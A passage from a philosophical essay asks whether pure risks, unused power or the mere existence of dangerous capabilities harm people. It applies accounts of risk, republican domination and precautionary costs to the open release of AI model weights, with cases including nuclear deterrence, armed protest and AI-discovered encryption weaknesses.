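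Bowen's own objection is that people want to avoid risk only as a means to avoiding harm. If Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski, and it snows but he doesn't go skiing, the snow does him no good. Similarly, Target wants to be free of risk because she doesn't want anyone to shoot her, and nobody did. To test this, Bowen imagines a woman who doesn't mind suffering a certain injury because she would receive enough compensation to make up for both the injury and the anxiety. We would find it very strange if she still objected to a mere risk of that injury.

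Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, describes the desire view as widely unpopular but defends it, arguing that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm. Bowen allows that risk might harm someone who hated being at risk for its own sake. But then Shooter would harm only people with this unusual aversion, and her game seems just as serious when the sleeper has ordinary desires.

### Can a probability hurt anyone?

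In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Rowe argues that neither subjective nor objective risk can hurt anyone. A subjective risk is someone's degree of belief, while an objective risk is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The writers he criticises treat objective probability as a frequency, so that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing tails because about half of a long run of tosses do.

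In Rowe's example of subjective risk, Adam is enjoying the weather on a park bench. Beth, who wants to kill him, loads what she reasonably believes is one bullet into a six-shooter, aims at him and pulls the trigger. She has loaded a blank by mistake, so Adam is in no danger, though Beth thinks there is a one in six chance that he will die. Rowe says that a belief in Beth's mind can't set back Adam's interests.

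Rowe argues that objective risk is not itself a harm. In his example, Beth has a lottery machine with 20 balls, wired to a loaded gun that fires at Adam if ball 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, the harm must begin when Beth presses the start button, because he is at no risk before then and the matter is settled once a ball comes out. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, sees that ball 13 won't come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who heard this wouldn't pay anything to stop the machine, but if the risk were itself a harm, it would be worth paying to remove it. Someone might object that real people can't make such predictions, but Rowe replies that this makes the risk depend on what people know, so it is subjective risk.

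Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), accepts much of this and changes the definition of objective probability. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, he takes it to be the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if they were as well informed about the relevant facts as it is possible to be. He then answers Rowe in three steps:

1. Facts outside anyone's mind fix what such a reasoner would believe, so the risk isn't only in Beth's mind. It is more like the temperature. A hot day can make it unsafe for someone to go running, even if she has no idea how hot it is.
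2. The harm to Adam begins when Beth presses the button, provided that pressing it makes it objectively possible for ball 13 to come out.
3. If a perfect predictor is possible, the best possible judgement is the predictor's, and the probability of ball 13 is zero. Adam then faces no risk, so the example can't show that risk is harmless. If no such predictor is possible, he may face a real risk, and his guardian may have good reason to pay.

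The third step answers Rowe's example, but it has an awkward consequence. A pure risk is one that never comes about. If earlier events determine everything that happens, and an ideal reasoner could know enough to work it out, that reasoner would give every pure risk a probability of zero, so there would be no pure risks to do harm. Stefánsson says his conclusion also holds in a deterministic world, so he has to assume that even the best-informed reasoner there couldn't foresee everything. Whether Shooter put Target at risk then depends on how much it is possible to know about a spinning cylinder.

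He also uses a different definition of harm. Like Rowe, he follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines harm as a setback to a legitimate interest, and he suggests that people have an interest in being safe. On the comparative account, he would also have to show that safety makes a life go better even when nothing happens. His own example makes this hard to believe. A woman has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress, but she never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. If she had a twin with a healthy heart who lived exactly the same way, it would be hard to name anything good in the twin's life that was missing from hers.

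Another of Bowen's arguments applies however we explain the harm. Suppose two people are at risk of an electric shock that would do each of them 100 units of harm. The first has a 0.5 chance of getting it and the second a 0.25 chance. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first suffers 50 units of harm just from being at risk and the second suffers 25. If both then get the shock, their total harms are 150 and 125, although we would normally say that the same shock had harmed them equally.

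Finkelstein's solution is that an injury absorbs the harm of the risk that led to it, so each person's total harm is 100. Bowen replies that the first person was already down by 50 and the second by 25, so the same shock must now harm one by 50 and the other by 75. That result is less absurd than Bowen thinks. A house worth 100 might sell for only 50 if it has an even chance of flooding, and a flood would then cost its owner the remaining 50. But the house lost value because buyers knew about the risk, and the argument about pure risk excludes losses that depend on people knowing of the danger. The example therefore gives us no reason to think that a danger nobody knows about harms anyone.

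### Wrong without harm

None of this excuses Shooter. Rowe and Bowen both deny that risk is a harm, but both think imposing a risk can be wrong. An act can wrong someone without harming them. Somebody who reads my diary and puts it back has wronged me even if I never find out and nothing comes of it.

Placani (2017) argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that wrongly imposing a risk on someone can itself harm them. She considers only risks that one person imposes on another intentionally, without consent and in order to bring about the risked harm. Acting for that reason is wrong unless something justifies it, such as self-defence. When the act also denies the victim's moral status, it sets back their interest in dignity, which Placani counts as a harm.

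Rowe replies that Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much when her gun holds a blank. If she harms him by insulting him, the harm in that case comes from how she acted, because the blank posed no objective risk. Bowen adds that only people can show disrespect, so Placani's account implies that the risk that I drop a tree on someone could harm him, but the risk that the wind blows it onto him could not, although the tree would do the same damage in either case.

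Bowen prefers to say that Shooter did wrong because she could so easily have killed Target. He borrows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's comparison between a ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but a slight breeze would knock the second one off. People may have a right that others not leave their wellbeing as precarious as the second ball. Roughly, Target has a right that Shooter not play the game if it leaves Target much worse off in a close possible world, meaning one very like ours. In such a world there is a bullet in the chamber, so Shooter violated Target's right even though nothing happened to her.

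Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, also discusses a right against having risks imposed on us, and notes that attempts to define it face notorious puzzles. He suggests that some of these puzzles come from the idea of risk, which we can understand in terms of either probability or what would normally happen. So even if people have this right, we still have to work out which risks violate it.

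In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) criticise both the view that pure risks are wrong because they harm people and the view that they are wrong because they reduce autonomy. They first object that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, whatever made the act wrong. For example, if it would be wrong to break a promise to a friend who has died, even though nobody would suffer, it could also be wrong to risk breaking it, and we don't need to find a harm or a lost option to explain why. Their second objection is that neither view can explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world, where a gun that didn't fire was never going to fire. They propose instead that Shooter acted wrongly because she raised the probability of the facts that would make killing Target wrong.

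A case for restriction can rest on this kind of wrong without the Risk Harm Thesis. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but the law bans all drunk driving because some drunk drivers kill people and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Bowen mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Even a strict follower of that principle can support the ban, since it prevents the harm that some of those drivers would do.

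The argument from unused options begins with the claim that an unused option can harm people who are exposed to it. To support that claim, it needs either the thesis that imposing a risk is itself a harm or some other harm. If imposing a risk is wrong but harmless, the risk doesn't support the claim, and the objection to imposing it rests on the chance that the option will be used and the harm that would do. If the gun could not have fired, and Shooter knew it, her game would have been in very poor taste but would not have endangered anyone.

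Accepting the thesis would also add only a limited amount to the case for restriction. A harm of 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives an expected harm of 0.1. On the crude measure that Bowen uses for the electrocutions, being at risk adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Counting risk as a harm can therefore at most double the expected harm on this measure, which would change a decision only when the dangers and benefits were already fairly close.

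### A published model that nobody misuses

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers. A man with a grudge against the hospital downloads the model, thinks about using it, but never tries. A patient has an operation there and goes home without hearing of the man or the model.

Shooter both owned the gun and pulled the trigger, but here those roles are split between two people. Rowe says Beth's lottery machine puts Adam at no risk until she turns it on, and the man has done nothing comparable to turning it on or pulling a trigger. He is more like a housemate who keeps a revolver in a drawer. Someone who knew about the man's temper might still say the patient was in more danger after he downloaded the model, but whether she came to harm would depend on a decision he never made.

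The developer, by contrast, has acted by publishing the model. Placani defines risking a harm as making it more likely, so the developer imposed a risk on the patient if publishing the model made an attack more likely than it would otherwise have been. The developer can impose this risk even though someone else would have to decide to attack. Someone who leaves loaded revolvers around a playground puts children in danger, even though a child would have to pick one up. However, if people could already download an equally capable model elsewhere, the developer may have added almost nothing to the patient's danger.

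The table applies each account to this case, assuming that publication did make an attack somewhat more likely.

| Account | Did anyone harm the patient? | What follows for the developer and the man |
|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein | Yes, if she would have preferred not to be at risk | The developer harmed her by raising the risk |
| Oberdiek | Only if she lost a meaningful part of her range of safe options | The developer did, if anyone; a slight risk may be like the trap in the forest |
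| Stefánsson | Possibly, if the best-informed reasoner would have given an attack some chance | The harm could begin when the developer published the model |
| Placani | Not on the grounds she gives | Neither of them acted in order to bring about harm |
| Rowe | No | The developer may still have acted wrongly |
| Bowen | No | The developer may have violated her right to be safe, if an attack could easily have happened |
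| Parr and Slavny | Their account doesn't require a harm | The developer acted wrongly if it was wrong to raise the chance of helping an attacker |

Placani's account fits the developer worst. In one case, a man called Martin puts obstacles on the course of a drag race because he wants it to be more dangerous. She excludes even him, because he doesn't want anyone to get hurt. Martin intends the danger, whereas a developer who publishes a model for its ordinary uses only foresees it. Her account would cover the man with the grudge if he attacked the hospital and failed, but by then he would have used the option.

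The trap is also a less useful comparison because a walker can set off a laid trap by herself. A model on a stranger's computer will do nothing to the patient unless the stranger decides to use it, so it is more like a trap still in its box. The weakness in the hospital's network is more like the undetected heart condition, since it was there before the developer published anything, but publication may have increased the number of people able to exploit it.

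The patient's best complaint is therefore that the developer made it too easy for someone to hurt her, and the strength of that complaint depends on how close anyone came to doing so. If neither the man with the grudge nor anyone else who had the model was ever going to use it, she has very little to complain about on any account of risk. Some philosophers would say she still has a complaint, because his power over her is objectionable in itself, even if he is certain not to use it.

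## Does it wrong people to be in someone's power, even if the power is never used?

The idea that power can be objectionable in itself comes from the republican theory of freedom, which is unrelated to the American party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him and lets him work, travel and marry as he likes. Republicans say this slave is still unfree, because he does everything with his master's permission, and the master could withdraw it tomorrow. They therefore reject the view that freedom is only the absence of interference. Their tradition goes back to ancient Rome, and its best-known modern defender is the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit.

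Republicans call the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person interferes. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that people interfere with a choice when they remove an option, replace it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. An employer who can sack a worker for her political opinions therefore dominates her at election time, even if he lets her say whatever she likes.

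This theory gives more direct support than any other to the idea that an unused option matters. A slave is still in his master's power even if the master is certain never to interfere, as long as the master holds back by choice and not because something stops him. This is true even if the slave is not afraid. Pettit says that someone who discovers years later that another person had this kind of power over her will recognise that she was badly placed at the time, even though she didn't know about it.

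It is harder to say whether the master harms the slave. On the comparative account, he does only if the slave is worse off than a free man who lived exactly the same life, which requires that freedom be good for people in itself. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, report that republicans usually link the value of freedom to wellbeing, while followers of Kant such as Rainer Forst base it on duty. If Forst is right, the master may wrong the slave without harming him. That wrong could still be a reason for a restriction, but it wouldn't show that an unused option does harm.

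Republicans object to only some of the power that people have over one another. Pettit is concerned with the basic liberties, meaning the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs. People have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone who could interfere. The law usually has to provide this protection, but sometimes social disapproval is enough.

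A master's goodwill is never enough, because he could lose it. His power must be controlled from outside. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) illustrates this with a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes whenever he makes the drinker wait, but he doesn't dominate the drinker, because he interferes on the drinker's terms.

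### Risks imposed at will

Most examples in this literature involve masters and slaves, tyrants and subjects, or husbands and wives. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) applies the theory to people who put others in danger. In one of its two cases, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. A car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of one resident, Mr O'Polka, whose wife complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in the test. In the other case, contractors sent cleaners into offices without telling them that people with COVID-19 had used the rooms. Ms Carrion had a similar experience at Citigroup. She didn't catch the virus, and the car didn't hit the boy, but both families felt wronged.

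According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, what they objected to was that someone else was deciding how much danger they should face. People who impose a risk dominate those who bear it to the extent that two conditions hold:

- **At will.** They can impose the risk whenever they please, without needing an independent justification.
- **With impunity.** They face no significant penalty for doing so and don't have to justify themselves to anyone.

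The Arizona trials met both conditions fairly well. Companies had moved their testing there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and nobody had to consult the residents.

How easily a person can get away also matters. A learner who dislikes the risks her swimming coach takes can find another coach, but Ms Carrion might have lost her job if she had refused to clean. But the person imposing the risk needn't be the more powerful one. If two drunk drivers are speeding towards each other, each driver's life depends on what the other does, so each dominates the other.

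Everyday risks are a problem for this account. Anyone who throws a frisbee in a park or drives to work puts strangers at some risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination gives us a reason against such activities, but that their benefits often outweigh it. Elsewhere they say that imposing a risk is likely to be wrong, whatever the benefits, if it creates a relationship of domination. It is hard to hold both views without a way to tell when benefits count, which they don't provide. They also accept that domination, like Oberdiek's appeal to autonomy, may not explain why it is wrong to endanger a baby, since Pettit's theory is about how adults should treat each other.

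### Is everyone in everyone's power?

Simpson argues that nobody who lives among other people could be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines three masters, none of them strong enough to control a slave alone, though any two could do it together. All three are kind and have no plans to join forces. Simpson says they still dominate the slave, because only their goodwill protects him, and Pettit doesn't accept goodwill as protection. But everyone, even a king or a general, is in much the same position as this slave, since there are always enough people nearby to overpower any one of us.

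Pettit can't simply deny that unorganised people have power, because his theory relies on it. In his theory, the state protects people from each other, and the people's ability to resist the state, by revolution if necessary, stops it from dominating them. Citizens have this power only together, like holidaymakers on a beach who could form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer. Simpson says that if citizens have power before they organise, so do the three masters, and the citizens could also turn on any individual they liked.

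Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. No one who lives nearby could overpower her alone, but any two could if they acted together. Even two who wanted to attack her couldn't do it together unless each knew that the other was willing and both knew of a plan, such as where to meet. Strangers seldom know this about each other, and asking around would be dangerous. They might become able to attack her, but they aren't able to yet, so they don't dominate her.

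It was different in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. If the white customers all knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer, they had power over him even when nobody said anything. Lovett and Pettit think citizens of a healthy democracy have power over their government for a similar reason, because anyone who protests against an abuse can expect others to back them.

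In his more recent paper, Pettit concludes more generally that if someone can interfere with you now, you are in their power, and you can object to that however unlikely they are to interfere. If someone might gain the ability later, you have reason to worry only to the degree that they are likely to gain it.

This answers Simpson, but it makes a concession. If the three masters live in the same house, one angry remark might be enough to bring them together, so the slave would be wise to flatter them all. Lovett and Pettit accept that he may have good reason to be afraid, but they attribute his fear to the probability that the masters will become able to act together. His worry is much the same as that of a slave with a single kind master, but the theory explains it by probability instead of domination.

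### Power or probability?

Some philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that probability can explain all these cases. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen 2023) lists both among the critics who say that republican freedom is impossible. Carter and Kramer measure freedom by the combinations of things a person could do, allowing for how likely it is that someone would stop them. Suppose that a slave has a 95 per cent chance of getting to market if he flatters his master but only a 60 per cent chance if he doesn't. On this measure, he is less free than a man who is sure to get there without flattering anybody, even if his master has never stopped him.

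Kramer also describes a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours are as free as before if there is almost no chance that the giant will come back to bully them.

Under both theories, almost any real slave is unfree, since real masters sometimes change their minds. The theories differ over the giant and anyone else who is certain to leave a power unused, which is the case where an option is merely available. A republican must say that the giant's neighbours live by his permission. Saying this seems right of a slave, who knows that the law will support his master, but it seems strained of people who may never see the giant again.

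Some republicans also think probability matters to freedom. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) discusses members of minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or sexual harassers. She argues that whether they are free can depend on what they are justified in believing about the probability of interference.

Niko Kolodny, whose book *The Pecking Order* (2023) Pettit is answering, has a different objection. He thinks our real objection to slavery is that it sets one person beneath another, and that republicans worry too much about what happens in imaginary worlds. On his view, one person subordinates another only within a real relationship in which the stronger uses or welcomes his power, or the weaker submits to it. The inequality matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. He also thinks an organisation can't subordinate anyone, because it makes no sense to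 rank a person below an organisation.

Pettit answers that a master's power is a fact about the actual world, even if he never uses it. He also thinks that people living under a despot complain mainly that he could hurt them, and only secondarily that he outranks them. Pettit's position seems stronger, because on Kolodny's view a master who never used or welcomed his power wouldn't subordinate a slave who refused to submit to it, even though he would still own the slave.

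If Kolodny is right, though, neither side in the dispute over open weights can base much of its argument on subordination, because a stranger with a dangerous model has no relationship with the people he could hurt, and a company can't subordinate its users. In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses Elena Icardi's objection that his account leaves out a kind of objectionable power that Dorothea Gädeke's theory of systemic domination covers.

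### Strangers with a dangerous model

The man with a grudge against the hospital might well dominate its patients. If he has the skill and hardware to attack it with the model he downloaded, and knows it, their treatment depends partly on his restraint. Hacking a hospital is a crime, so he could not attack with impunity if the police were likely to catch him. But if they would struggle to trace him, the law does little to check his power.

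Most people who download the same model are not in his position, because they don't know how to attack a hospital. They might learn, but on Pettit's view the patients should worry about this only to the degree that it is likely. Pettit's answer to Simpson therefore weakens the republican case against open release. It avoids the conclusion that domination is everywhere, but it means that much of the danger from strangers has to be judged by its probability, as in ordinary risk assessment.

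The jogger is safe from most pairs of strangers because a would-be attacker needs an accomplice and can't easily find one. If a very capable model could do the accomplice's share of the work, that person would already have the power to attack, without first having to recruit anyone. So the more a model can do for an unskilled user, the more people it gives a power that republicans object to even if it is never used.

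The developer also has power over the patients, even before it releases anything. If it can release a model whenever it likes, without penalty or any duty to consult anyone, it is in much the same position as the companies that tested cars in Arizona. On this theory, people could object to that power even if the developer decided not to release the model.

### Companies that keep the model to themselves

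Restriction leaves the dangerous ability with whoever keeps the weights. Jeremy Howard, of the research group fast.ai, makes this the centre of his case against licensing the development of powerful models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they could for a pen or a computer. Rules that demanded such a guarantee would, he argues, force companies to keep their models to themselves and offer the public a narrow service, leaving the people inside those companies with far more power than everyone else.

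Howard expects this gap to grow, because people with full access to a model can use it to build better ones. Others would try to get access through theft, bribery or jobs at the companies. A board that decided who could build the most powerful models might itself become the most powerful group in the world. He fears the result would be a society of "haves" and "have-nots", and says such differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience.

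Howard was writing in July 2023, when the best open models were clearly behind GPT-4. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gap at about six months. A gap that short is much less alarming, as long as developers keep publishing. Howard also pointed out that many of the people behind the proposal he was criticising had links to OpenAI or Google. OpenAI has since signed an open letter in favour of open weights, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and over a hundred other companies.

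Alexander himself worries about dependence. He argues that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, whereas a company like OpenAI or Anthropic lets people use its model only as long as they follow its rules. If AI becomes essential to daily life, he thinks this could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

This is very close to the complaint about the kind master. A company may never cut off a customer unfairly, but the customer still depends on its restraint. How serious this is depends on how hard it is to leave. Someone who can switch to a rival service in an afternoon is like the swimmer who can change coaches, while a clinic that has built all its records around one company's model is closer to Ms Carrion. Pettit says that the basic liberties vary with technology, so a company's power over a model also matters more if people need the model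 for work or communication.

Howard says that a model can't do harm unless someone uses it, and he mostly fears that the companies will use their power to censor people or shape what they believe. He doesn't rely on the republican argument, which could be made against that power even if the companies never abused it. But anyone who makes that argument against the companies' unused power has to accept it against strangers' unused power too, and vice versa.

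People with equal power can still dominate each other, as the two drunk drivers do, so giving everyone the same power by publishing the weights doesn't remove the problem. A downloaded copy protects its owner against the company, because the company can't take it back. Pettit calls this kind of protection anti-power. But if the model is dangerous, the copy also gives its owner power over other people. Howard answers that most people are decent and would use open models to defend themselves and others. Republicans don't count such goodwill as protection, so this defensive use would reduce domination only if it stopped attackers.

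### What would make either power less arbitrary?

Republican theorists want outside control over whoever holds a power. For an AI company, this could mean clear rules about when it may suspend a customer, a right of appeal to someone outside the company, and a law requiring it to explain its decisions. Customers who could move their data to a rival would also be less dependent on it. A safety policy that the company can rewrite at will is more like the master's kindness than a law. Maheshwari and Nyholm would also give people who bear a risk some say in the decision to impose it, so a developer might have to hear from hospitals before publishing a model that could attack them.

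A government that controls access to AI needs checks of its own, including elections and courts. Howard's licensing board would be less threatening if people could challenge its decisions and vote out the politicians who appointed it. Lovett and Pettit warn that such checks may fail where governments intimidate people or citizens no longer care about politics.

It is harder to control strangers who have downloaded a model. They can't consult everyone they might endanger, nobody knows who most of them are, and courts can punish only those who are caught. Some of Howard's own proposals would help. He wants governments to regulate how people use AI and to protect sensitive equipment. If DNA printers were built not to make dangerous sequences, someone with the weights would have less power over everyone else, even without restrictions on the model.

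So whether the theory favours open release or restriction depends on the case. It supports restriction most strongly when a model would let many people do grave harm, the law could not stop or trace them, and the company that kept the model would be under effective public control. If the company answered to nobody, keeping the weights from the public would protect people from strangers but would leave them in the company's power.

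## What do people pay because a dangerous capability exists?

A hospital that hears of a new hacking tool may hire security consultants or drop its plan to let patients book appointments online. It then loses money or a useful service even if nobody ever attacks it, and this loss counts whether or not pure risk or domination is itself a harm. Its staff and patients may also be afraid. These losses are the most tangible harm from an unused option, and they arise because people know about the danger and respond to it.

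Suppose a hospital has a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would cost it $10 million, and that $50,000 of better defences would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The hospital should buy them, because they reduce its expected loss from attacks from $100,000 to $20,000. It spends that $50,000 even if no attack comes. The tool's expected cost to the hospital is therefore $70,000, made up of $50,000 for defences and $20,000 in remaining expected losses. An analyst who counted only expected damage would put the danger at $20,000 and leave out the spending on defences.

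The hospital pays for precautions only because it thinks somebody might attack. That expense is a harm even if nobody attacks, but it depends on how likely people think an attack is. A republican, by contrast, objects to the power to attack, however unlikely its use.

### Existence, knowledge and release

If a laboratory builds the tool and tells nobody, the hospital spends nothing. Once the news gets out, the hospital starts spending, even if the laboratory keeps the tool to itself. If the laboratory then publishes the tool, the hospital may have to spend more, and sooner, because thousands of people could attack it instead of a few.

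Restricting release can prevent only the extra spending that publication causes. The hospital would still spend what it would have spent anyway once it learned that somebody had the tool. Keeping the tool's existence secret could prevent that spending too, but a hospital that doesn't know about the tool can't defend itself against it. A developer who announces that a model is too dangerous to publish also reveals that such a model is possible, so announcing a restriction may cause some of the fear.

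### Guns that nobody fires

In *When Guns Threaten the Public Sphere* (2021), the law professors Joseph Blocher and Reva Siegel argue that governments regulate guns to prevent intimidation as well as injury. In their main example, people protesting Michigan's COVID-19 lockdown entered the state capitol on 30 April 2020, some carrying rifles, and several stood in the gallery above the senators. Some legislators wore bulletproof vests. Nobody fired a shot, but two weeks later the legislature cancelled a session rather than meet during another armed protest.

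Blocher and Siegel think that people need to be able to speak, vote and assemble without fear, and that guns can take this freedom away without hurting anyone. There is some evidence that guns have this effect on ordinary protesters. In 2021, people told the researcher Diana Palmer that they would be less likely to attend a demonstration, carry a sign or bring their children if others there had guns. People don't always act on their stated intentions, however.

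Blocher and Siegel describe the protesters as using their guns to intimidate, so this case is closer to the challenge to a duel, where somebody has already acted, than to mere availability. A rifle kept at home doesn't stop people from speaking in the capitol unless they expect its owner to bring it. In January 2021 the commission that runs the building banned openly carrying guns inside, which restricted the display without taking away anyone's gun.

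No similar rule could work for AI, because nobody can see who has downloaded a model. People may still give things up because of what strangers could do. A woman might take her photographs off the internet because anyone could feed them to an image generator, even if nobody would have done so. Restricting the release of downloadable generators could spare her this loss, but not if strangers could do the same thing through an online service.

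Supporters of open carry reply that weapons can also protect people who speak out. In the 1960s, armed Black volunteers called the Deacons for Defense guarded civil rights workers in Louisiana. Defenders of nuclear weapons make a similar argument.

### Populations as hostages

Under nuclear deterrence, a government prevents an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's country in return. In the 1960s, the theologian Paul Ramsey compared this to tying babies to the front bumpers of cars so that everyone drives carefully, which would be a terrible way to prevent accidents even if no baby were ever hurt. The philosopher Steven Lee later argued that deterrence is a form of hostage-holding, because it tries to control a government by threatening its civilians, who have agreed to nothing.

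Michael Walzer replied to Ramsey in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the babies would suffer from being tied to the cars, while people living under deterrence go about their lives as usual, though he still thought the threat immoral. Most of these hostages do hardly notice the threat, but they pay for it. According to *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices. More than $900 billion of this went on defending against other countries' weapons.

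Fear of war may also have led people to save less. The economist Joel Slemrod compared 20 rich countries in 1990 and found that where an extra 10 per cent of the population thought a world war was likely, the private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower. It makes sense to save less if you doubt you will live to spend the money. But countries differ in many other ways, so this correlation can't show that fear was the cause.

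The usual defence of deterrence is that it also protects the hostages. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and he thought nuclear weapons were part of the reason. If the weapons prevented a third world war, they left most people better off on the comparative account, even after counting the money spent on them and the worry they caused. Nobody knows what would have happened without them, and the peace depended partly on luck. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Lee's objection could still hold if deterrence worked, because holding people hostage can be wrong even when it keeps them safe.

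This defence does not work well for open AI models. Deterrence works only if an attacker knows who would strike back, so an anonymous person with a downloaded model deters nobody. A model that can find security flaws protects people mainly by helping them fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.

All these harms occurred even though governments never released nuclear weapons to the public, which is about as strict as a restriction can be. Nearly all of them arose because a few governments had the weapons and everyone knew it.

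### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption scrambles messages, payments and medical records so that nobody can read them without the key. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the threat "significant". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to iTnews' *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm*.

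That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, they urged organisations to move as soon as possible to newer cryptographic methods that should withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but the newer methods don't share them. Both companies restricted access to the findings and refused to publish how they had found the weaknesses. They also moved up the upgrade of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

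Such upgrades are expensive. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA told operators of national security systems to list everything that relies on the old encryption methods and to plan for new hardware where necessary. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they must isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately. The burden will vary by organisation. Britain's target date for large organisations is the start of 2031, but a security lecturer quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* thought 2035 might be soon enough for a small bakery.

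Most of this bill isn't due to AI, because governments were already preparing for quantum computers. The White House (2024) gave that reason in a report to Congress. According to MeriTalk, the report put the cost for priority federal systems at about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate was very uncertain and left out national security systems. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to move faster before Vought (2026) sent them instructions in June, in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

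The AI discoveries only added to the hurry. If a company brings a $10 million upgrade forward from 2030 to 2027, and money earns 5 per cent a year, paying three years early costs about $1.4 million rather than the full $10 million. But haste can add much more than lost interest. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed upgrade costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems down. He blames part of the panic on secrecy, because the people who know the details can't discuss them and everyone else has to guess.

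Nobody had released the models or the findings, so open release caused none of this. If the companies had kept quiet, most organisations would have carried on with their old plans, so the immediate cause was knowing about the danger. But the danger was that others could find the same weaknesses, and the two companies pointed out that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Keeping the models back could still save a lot of money by giving organisations time to upgrade in an orderly way. If anyone could have downloaded a model that found the weaknesses, organisations might have had only weeks to upgrade.

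Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, though he doesn't claim that it did. If it did, the public spent no money or effort during those years guarding against a danger it hadn't heard of, but it also lost the chance to prepare calmly.

### Preparing for a model that nobody has released

Anthropic's Mythos Preview had prompted defensive work several months earlier. In April 2026, while keeping the model from general release, the company started Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use it to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

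Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* quotes Anthropic as expecting such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the aim was to let the partners fix their software before this model or a similar one became widely available.

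So the partners were preparing for a release they expected from some developer. Anthropic could give them more time by withholding its own model for longer, but they would still have to do this work. According to the same article, Anthropic hadn't trained the model for security work, and its hacking skills came from general training in coding and reasoning. Other developers may therefore produce the same skills just by training models to program better. Restriction could avoid most of this work only if every capable developer held back.

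The $100 million isn't a good measure of that cost. Anthropic set the price of the credits itself, and running the model may cost it less. But the figure leaves out the time the partners' engineers spend checking and repairing the flaws, which could be worth more than the credits.

### Was the money well spent anyway?

The weaknesses in both AI cases existed before anybody built the models, so the spending may look like a benefit because organisations are finally fixing them.

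Suppose somebody invents a tool that opens every common door lock. The locks were always vulnerable to it, and once the tool exists, a householder is right to spend money on a better lock. But she would be better off if nobody had invented the tool, because her old lock would still keep burglars out. The comparative account compares her situation with that one, not with the one where the tool exists and she keeps her old lock.

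The objection is stronger when somebody else would have exploited the weakness anyway. Human hackers find software flaws without AI, and quantum computers may eventually break the old encryption. Organisations would therefore have had to pay for some repairs anyway, and if a model makes those repairs cheaper, that is a benefit. Only the extra or earlier spending counts against the capability. This is probably a small share of the total for the encryption upgrade, but it may be larger for obscure software flaws that nobody would have found without a model like Mythos Preview.

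### Does unfounded fear count?

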